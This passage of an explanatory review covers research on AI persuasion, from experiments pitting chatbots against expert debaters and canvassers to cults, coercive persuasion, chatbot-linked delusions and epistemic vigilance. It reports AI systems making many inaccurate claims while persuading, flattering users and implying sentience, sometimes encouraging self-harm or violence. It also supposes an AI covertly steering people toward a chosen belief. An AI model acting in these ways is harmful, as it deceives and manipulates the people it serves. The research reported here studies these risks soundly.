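Some methods were also crude. In the deep canvassing experiments, stories persuaded people when arguments on the same topics did not, and eBay spent heavily on advertising to customers who needed no persuading. Exposure was also tiny. Lewis and Rao estimate that even an intense online campaign gets only about 2% of the attention that a person gives to advertising, and the advertising they studied cost 14 cents per person. The results suggest that one more conventional advert late in a presidential race can have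 little effect, since even choosing the best of a thousand adverts would gain only about one percentage point over the average. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a long conversation with an AI that can answer each person's objections, because none of these campaigns could offer one.

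## How persuasive is conversation with AI, and where do the gains stop?

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have run several of the largest experiments on how much conversations with AI change what people think and do, including the petition study described earlier.

### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the four experiments mentioned earlier that compared AI with human persuaders. In three of them, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then had a text chat of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political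 topic.

The humans had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
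| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are calculated from the AI's average over three experiments. The last uses only the experiment with the coached debaters, who trailed the AI by 6.0 points in that experiment before coaching. The coaching let them question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

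Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Because most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations, the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which could understate the effect of an exceptionally persuasive person. Still, the researchers could detect no differences in ability among the debaters.

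Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. This is superhuman persuasion only in the weaker sense, since about half the opponents still did not support the proposal.

### Speed and quantity

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limits lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

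Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restrictions changed the pace of the conversation as well as the number of claims, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the number of claims caused the variation.

At equal speed, the AI was no better than trained debaters at choosing what to say. Its lead seems to have come from doing more of what debaters do, and nothing in these results suggests that it understood its listeners more deeply. The website blocked pasting, so debaters might have closed part of the gap if they could have pasted in prepared answers.

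### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but a three-point difference would be easy to miss in their smaller study.

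| Change to the AI | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points to how far it moves opinion. A leading model of 2025 moved opinion by about 10.6 points. On this trend, a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move it by 12.2 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much would move it by 13.8. Reaching 30 points would take more than a trillion times the computing power of the 2025 model.

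Later training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equally large differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would persuade best, then used its predictions to choose replies. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

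Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. But Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that training on persuasive texts made a small model more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. They had first trained that model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, so the two results are hard to compare.

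In the *Levers* study, telling the AI to use facts made it more persuasive than any other strategy did. Telling it to use deep canvassing made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could, although human canvassers have used that method to change attitudes in ways that lasted for months. *Levers* suggests that such methods may work worse when people think the listener lacks empathy.

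Personalisation helped surprisingly little, given the fear Cambridge Analytica caused. The AI received people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some experiments also facts such as age, education and party. No method of using this information increased the persuasive effect by more than one point.

According to Dalmiere and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 with personal information about someone had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. If the human had a 50% chance of succeeding, GPT-4 would have about a 64% chance. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation.

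The small gain could mean that the same arguments work on nearly everyone. It could also mean that current models can't tell which arguments suit which people, which would fit digital twins' poor record at telling people apart. A superior intelligence could get better at matching arguments to people, but this would help little if the same arguments work on nearly everyone.

### The cost in accuracy

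The more persuasive an AI was, the less accurate it tended to be. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

Listeners' own judgment offered little protection against false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether listeners felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

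Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training they had tried would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

To get the 15.9 figure, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. The figure is therefore the best result from the methods available in early 2025, not an upper limit on what an AI could do.

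### Where more information would stop helping

Gains from adding claims might run out, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, and that the rise from 12 to 37 claims produced the whole 4.2 points. Another 4.2 points would then require another tripling, to about 110 claims, and the next 4.2 would require about 350. At the AI's usual density, even 110 claims would take nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading, and most people would stop before the end.

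This curve describes only the effect of quantity, and nobody knows why quantity works. A long list may persuade because one item suits the listener, in which case an AI that knew the right item would need only one sentence. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, and then a short list would not work even if the AI knew them better.

Economic theory sets a limit on persuasion, but only for perfectly rational listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the listener knows how the persuader decides what to reveal and allows for it. A message can raise or lower such a listener's belief, but the average belief over all the messages the persuader might send must equal the listener's starting belief.

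Suppose a voter thinks a plan has a 30% chance of working and will back it only if that chance reaches 50%. The persuader's best policy is to recommend the plan whenever it would work, and also in three out of seven cases when it wouldn't. The voter then hears a recommendation 60% of the time, and when they do, the plan has a 50% chance of working. No persuader, however intelligent, can win this voter's support more than 60% of the time, because the voter's estimates must average 30%, and 60% of 50% is 30%.

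Cheng and You tested persuaders mainly on AI listeners. The people in Hackenburg's experiments were apparently not rational in this sense, since on average they moved towards whatever position the AI was told to defend. The theorem's protection therefore doesn't apply to them, though it would come closer to applying to people who learned to allow for an AI's motives.

### Conspiracy theories and candidates

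Opinions on policy proposals are fairly easy to change, because many people have hardly thought about them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a harder case, belief in conspiracy theories. They asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

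AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people were not inherently better at resisting AI that misled them than AI that informed them. However, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote conspiracy theories.

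In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with AI about candidates during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

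These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The smaller American effects fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns have weak effects, because by late 2024 few Americans had much left to learn about Trump.

### From opinions to actions

The number of claims predicts changes of opinion much better than it predicts action. In the first of the petition experiments, AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. Across 15 versions of the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that support for the petition rose more when people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but they found no such link between learning and signing (−0.15).

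Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among supporters. The choice of strategy mattered less for action than for opinion. In the second experiment, the worst of eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points, and the best, which let the AI combine all the others, raised it by 23.7.

Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked participants to write mock social media posts. An AI that argued against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but one that promoted a theory had little effect on them, even though it had changed participants' beliefs.

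An AI can still beat professionals at getting people to act. In their fourth experiment with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Clark and others, using an earlier version of the results, reported a lead of 10.8 points in June 2026.

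The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual gifts achieve, and donors rated it higher than the canvassers on everything from emotional appeal to helping them plan. But the canvassers were typing to strangers, and they probably didn't develop their skill that way. Nobody slowed the AI down in this experiment, so we can't tell whether it would still have outperformed the canvassers at human speed.

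### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated their proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donation group a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

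The decay seems to slow over time. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If opinions had kept losing 60% of the remaining shift every month, only about 1% would have been left after five months. In the later study, about 15% remained, usually after more than five months. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part stays.

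As a second illustration, suppose 5% of a country's voters have one such conversation and the lasting effect on each is 1.9 points. Average agreement across all voters then rises by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. If the conversations take place in the last few days before a vote, when the effect is still 12.9 points, the average rises by about 0.6 points.

The number of people who talk to the AI therefore matters at least as much as how persuasive it is. Improving the AI's effect from 12.9 points to the 15.9 estimated in *Levers* would increase the total effect by less than a quarter, while getting half of all voters to talk to it instead of one in twenty would multiply the total by ten. The owner of a popular assistant already has a large audience. But the researchers paid their participants, and it is unclear how many people would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with an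 AI without pay.

### Repeated contact, voice and rivals

These experiments measured the effects of one or a few conversations on a topic, and nobody knows whether the effects add up over many. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift would eventually peak at about 21.5 points just after each conversation (12.9 ÷ 0.6) and fall to 8.6 before the next. The true figure could be lower, because the AI would run out of new things to say, or higher, if people came to trust it.

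None of these experiments tested the effect of trust, since the persuaders were strangers. A friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than the AI with a single sentence. An assistant that someone has relied on for two years might have a similar advantage, but the experiments were too short to test this.

Voice could reduce the AI's lead because the AI could no longer deliver several times as many claims as a human in the same time. Reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes at a normal pace, and a human can talk just as fast. Tone of voice and physical presence might help humans further, or a warm artificial voice might help the AI. The effect of voice itself may be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

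In a real campaign, both sides would have an AI, but none of these experiments had two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person. The closest evidence is from Costello and colleagues, who found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. That suggests that much of one AI's influence may last only until another AI argues against it. If so, who decides which AI people talk to would matter more than which AI argues better.

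The stakes were also low. People gave up part of a £1 bonus or signed a petition, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts against self-interest remains untested.

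## Cults, coercive persuasion and the limits of control over a person

Communist prisons in the 1950s and some religious cults since then have controlled where people lived, whom they met and what they heard, often for years. No AI experiment has come close to that degree of control, so writers who believe that one mind can take over another often cite these cases. The psychologist Edgar Schein called the method coercive persuasion, meaning an attempt to change beliefs by controlling a person's surroundings, contacts and rewards. Its popular name is brainwashing, a word the journalist Edward Hunter brought into English in 1950.

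### Prisoners in Korea

After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners and one Briton refused to go home, and many people in the West feared that China had found an irresistible way to control minds. But Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners* puts the number of captured Americans at 7,433, so about 3 in 1,000 refused. Schein estimates in *Brainwashing* (1960) that more than 40% of the prisoners died in their first six months, but even among the survivors, less than 1% refused.

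Far more prisoners on the other side refused to go home. About 22,600 communist soldiers did not return, and according to *The Hijacked War*, two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan. Many of the Chinese had earlier fought for the Nationalists, who now ruled Taiwan, and anti-communist prisoners used violence to control some of the compounds. The higher number therefore doesn't mean that the captors of these prisoners were hundreds of times more persuasive.

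Schein interviewed returning American prisoners and found virtually no ideological conversion. Collaboration was much more common. Depending on the definition, between 10% and 70% of the prisoners had done something to help the enemy, such as signing a peace petition or making a broadcast. The Chinese achieved this by breaking up the prisoners' society. They separated officers from their men, recruited informers, held back letters and gave extra food to anyone who cooperated. Their lectures had less effect, partly because they were crude. One lecturer, for example, told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) concludes that the indoctrination was not very effective but the social control was.

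### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

Western civilians in mainland prisons, especially in Peking, went through a much more intense programme that the Chinese called thought reform. Schein divides it into two phases. In the first, hunger, exhaustion, humiliation and isolation from home wore down prisoners' confidence in who they were. In the second, prisoners found relief by coming to see their own past as their captors did.

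Most of the pressure to confess came from cellmates who had gone further in their own reform. They pressed the newcomer day and night to admit guilt, and they offered the only friendship available, on condition that the newcomer confessed sincerely. Schein thought that when three or more people seem to reach the same view independently, their agreement is almost impossible to resist psychologically. After their release, some prisoners insisted that they had been spies and had deserved their punishment, although there was no evidence that they had spied.

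Few of these changes lasted. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners soon after their release into Hong Kong, and counted only one as a true convert. He had heard of one or two more among scores of others. Three or four years later, most of the 25 were more hostile to communism than before their arrest. But they still felt fear and guilt, and Lifton thought that nobody who had been through the process ever completely lost the view of the world it had taught them. Schein found that a few of the Americans who had seemed converted went on believing in their own guilt. Others wavered, or wondered how they could ever have believed it. Schein thought a change was more likely to last if it fitted the person's other values and people at home supported it.

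One convert in 25 is 4%, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. Lifton also met only people whom China had released, so he would have missed any convert who stayed. His results are good evidence that intense pressure often fails to produce beliefs that survive a return home, but much weaker evidence about people who never leave. Schein saw massive conformity among the Chinese population, but also noted the burst of criticism when Mao briefly invited it.

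The CIA feared that its enemies had a secret technique for controlling minds and looked for one of its own. From 1953, its MKUltra programme paid for experiments with LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, often on people who had not consented. Some of the experiments did lasting damage, but damaging a mind takes far less understanding than controlling it. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the programme, eventually concluded that the effects were too unpredictable for use in operations. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, but the surviving records show no reliable method of control.

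### Who joins a cult

The sociologist Eileen Barker found that, of about 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's overnight workshops in 1979, about 90% had no further involvement. Only 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were members two years later. She was checking a belief, held by many parents in the 1970s, that the church, whose members the press called Moonies, could turn a student into a full-time disciple in a weekend. Another summary of her study, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, gives a looser figure of under 25% for those who joined for more than a week, and adds that fewer than one in 200 of all visitors to the church's centres were in the movement two years later.

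Barker had unusually good access. Barker (2011) recalls obtaining independent funding and a complete list of British members, choosing interviewees at random from that list, and living in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Her findings therefore did not depend on angry former members or on people the church had picked.

Opponents of cults replied that 4% was remarkably high. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and those who did then went home to their jobs and families. The point is fair, since no election campaign gets 4% of people to give up their careers. But the guests had chosen to come, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have joined some other demanding group. Either way, the workshops were nothing like the imagined super-cult that could attract almost anyone.

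### The dispute over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returning prisoners with Schein, became the best-known defender of the idea that cults brainwash people. In *The process of brainwashing*, she describes a couple who had been loving parents before joining a cult in West Virginia. When their 23-month-old son allegedly hit or pushed the leader's grandchild, the leader told them to make him apologise or no one would go to heaven. The father beat him for more than two and a half hours while the mother was in the room, and the boy allegedly died as a result.

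Such a case is hard to explain unless the leader had great influence over the parents. But Singer met the couple through their lawyers, and defendants benefit if a court believes somebody else controlled them. Court cases also leave out the people who walked away when a leader asked for something terrible.

In the 1980s, the American Psychological Association had Singer chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987, one of the association's boards declined to endorse the group's report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position, though critics of Singer often cite its decision as a ruling that brainwashing is a myth.

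Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that the theory of brainwashing spread because it let parents, former members and society's leaders avoid blame, and gave rival religions and some clinicians a way to attack the new religious groups. That may explain the theory's popularity, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, argue that political and ideological values also influence how sociologists respond to conflicts between theories, including the conflict over brainwashing.

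### Who stays

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki gave brainwashing theory a more defensible form in 1998 by asking why members don't leave, instead of why they join. He quoted Kent's view that brainwashing is useful for keeping members rather than getting them. Someone who has given a group their savings, married inside it and lost touch with old friends would lose nearly everything by leaving. Zablocki thought that leaving could also be psychologically difficult, because people may be unable to imagine who they would be outside the group. His critic Dick Anthony replied that this was the old, discredited theory in vaguer language.

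Barker's figures fit the distinction between joining and staying. Only 8% of the workshop guests joined for more than a week, but almost half of those who did were still members two years later. This is partly due to selection, since people who disliked the group had already left. Isolation can still matter without being very powerful, because its effect accumulates every month. If half of a group's members leave every two years, or about 2.9% a month, only 3% will remain after ten years. If isolation cuts the rate to 1% a month, 30% will remain.

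What happens after people join also appears to matter in the worst cases. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, about a third of them children. Most of the adults had joined a church that promised racial equality and help for the poor. By the end they lived in a remote jungle clearing with armed guards, and their leader, Jim Jones, controlled their passports and mail. Many had no real choice about dying, so the death toll does not measure how many people he had persuaded.

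### Delusions among chatbot users

Some people have lost touch with reality while talking to a chatbot, even though a chatbot can't lock them in or read their mail. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 19 people who had reported psychological harm, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some users thought they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and one tried to found a church. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

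The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 10%. When users mentioned violence, the chatbot encouraged them in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

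Moore and colleagues kept only conversations that showed signs of delusion, so their study can't show how common such cases are. Larger datasets give a better idea. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a Danish team's search of the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients.

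| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | under 0.1% |
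| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose chatbot use seemed to harm their mental health | 0.07% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that its system wrongly flags some users, as any test for something rare will. The hospital figures are probably too low, because doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed and had acted on them.

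### Cause or prior vulnerability

We can't conclude from any of these rates that chatbots make people ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so we would expect many users to show signs of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, which would mean about 200,000 among 800 million users. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause another 20,000 cases a year, but a doctor could not tell which patients those were.

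The patients' histories suggest that chatbots more often worsen an illness than create one. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had triggered symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Twenty-five of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. But 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose AI use was harmless. People may be especially vulnerable during a first episode, or doctors may ask new patients more questions about what they have been doing.

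Other causes are often present. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man with drug-induced mania. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, correctly concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Still, a system that repeatedly confirms a false belief is unlikely to help someone struggling to doubt it.

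Researchers also have difficulty separating cause from effect in dependence on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that people who use chatbots compulsively tend to have more symptoms of mental illness. It's unclear whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use them more. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much time to spend, so the trial couldn't show whether heavy use was the cause.

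### Could an assistant replace control of surroundings?

The evidence from prisons and cults suggests that how far a person can be persuaded depends heavily on what else they hear. A superior intelligence running the Peking prison would probably have won more converts than the Chinese did, by spotting which prisoners were predisposed and what each one needed. It would probably also have lost many of those converts once they went home to people who disagreed.

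Some users isolate themselves, although an AI assistant can't force them to. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, describes people who withdraw from human contact over days or weeks as their attention narrows to the chatbot. Schein observed that prisoners who couldn't talk freely to one another lost their best means of checking their own judgement. Someone who takes every doubt to the same assistant could also lose that check. Sharma and colleagues found users who called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

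Leaving can also be hard. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied invented rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next. An assistant that held years of someone's memories, plans and confidences would be even harder to give up.

The Chinese officials who practised thought reform knew what they wanted their prisoners to believe, but in the reported chatbot delusions nobody seems to have chosen the belief. The AI mostly encouraged users in a direction they had already taken. These cases are evidence that constant agreement can lead vulnerable people far from reality. They are weaker evidence that an AI could lead people to any belief, because at some point it would have to disagree with them, and they could stop listening. An AI aiming for a particular result could try to avoid disagreeing by encouraging only the ideas that led people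 towards that result.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential to distort their beliefs or choices. Companies partly train their models on such ratings, which could make the problem worse without anyone intending it.

Companies could test whether an assistant's influence accumulates by giving consenting users a version that slightly favours one of two equally good charities, then tracking for a year what they believe and how often they ask anyone else. A company replacing a flattering model could switch a random group of users early and compare their mental health with that of users still on the old model. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, but it did not report whether fewer users became ill.

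## How individuals and populations resist and adapt to persuasion

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have evolved mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them, which it calls epistemic vigilance. Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, extended the theory in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which claims that people are much harder to influence than most writers on propaganda and advertising assume.

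Listeners check whether a speaker is competent and whether they have a motive to deceive, since a good informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Listeners also compare the message with what they already believe, and if it seems implausible, they want a good argument or a trusted source before they change their minds. Even two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

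Mercier thinks that when people misjudge whom to trust, they usually trust too little. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he gave the example of a neighbour who asks to borrow a drill. Refusing keeps the drill safe, but people easily overlook the future favours they lose by refusing. They also learn less, because they never find out whether the neighbour would have returned it. This may help explain why the most trusting participants in experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi were also the best at judging whom to trust. Harkness (2020) mentions this finding in a review of Mercier's book.

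### Why listening has to pay

The evolutionary argument for vigilance starts from the fact that nobody has to listen. If messages harmed listeners on average, natural selection would favour those who ignored them, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. Suppose a true message is worth b to a listener who believes it, a lie costs a believer c, and a share q of messages are lies. Believing everything pays only if

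(1 − q) × b > q × c

If believing a lie does four times as much harm as believing a truth does good, people who can't tell them apart should stop listening once more than 20% of messages are lies. But if they can reject 80% of lies while mistakenly rejecting only 10% of truths, they benefit from listening until about 53% of messages are lies. Checking messages therefore lets people listen to far more speakers.

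In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier compares human communication to an omnivore's diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, whereas rats and humans will try almost anything and so have to be more careful. In communication, chimpanzees are like koalas, since they usually ignore even a helpful pointing finger. Mercier rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible listeners slowly catch up with clever liars. If he is right, tired or distracted people should become more stubborn, not more gullible.

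But the argument requires only that people benefit from listening on average, which can be true even when deception is common. In the example, if half of all messages were lies, people would still benefit from listening even though 18% of the messages they believed were false. *Book Review*, an essay on Mercier's book from the website Traditions of Conflict, makes a similar objection. It agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

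### Truth bias, repetition and fraud

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted people during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic belief.

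People are also poor at judging from a stranger's manner whether the stranger is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine found that people leaned towards belief even when he had made them highly suspicious. Levine thinks this default is useful because most communication is honest. If one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time, whereas someone as accurate as the judges in the 2006 paper would be right only 60% of the time. Levine accepts that this default lets an occasional liar succeed.

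People seem more sceptical of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 publications in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated true news about 0.60 on average and false news about 0.36. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so people doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. They were sceptical of headlines that favoured their political opponents, but showed no clear bias about those that favoured their own side. These results support Mercier, but the researchers had asked participants to judge accuracy, a prompt that people scrolling through a feed don't get. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a review of 31 American studies in which people were more likely to call news true if it was familiar.

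People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of both those and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) analysed 182 studies of the effect. An earlier review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put its size at about half a standard deviation. Repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict what people know, according to *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024). *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites evidence that the effect can still appear after a month.

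*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* defends the habit of believing repeated claims, using a model in which the habit makes people more accurate if their sources are usually right. People can also resist it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that repetition made advertising claims seem truer, but not when people were concentrating on accuracy.

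Mercier himself points out that people also often fail to notice when several speakers got their information from the same source. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a witness is three times as likely to make it if it is true. One witness should raise your estimate to 25%, and five independent witnesses should raise it to 96%. If the other four are only repeating the first, your estimate should stay at 25%. Anyone who can run thousands of convincing accounts could easily exploit this mistake.

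Fraud is evidence against Mercier's view. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to it in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a man posing as a doctor. But a fraud can be profitable even if nearly everybody resists it. If an email reaches ten million people and 100 of them pay, 99.999% did not fall for it. The computer scientist Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that some scammers tell absurd stories on purpose, so that only the most trusting people reply and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. An AI could remove the need to save time this way, because it can keep up a long conversation with every doubtful recipient at little cost.

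Mercier adds that many false beliefs have little effect on behaviour. Most of the people who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizzeria did no more than leave it one-star reviews, although one man went there with a rifle.

### How populations have responded to adverts and propaganda

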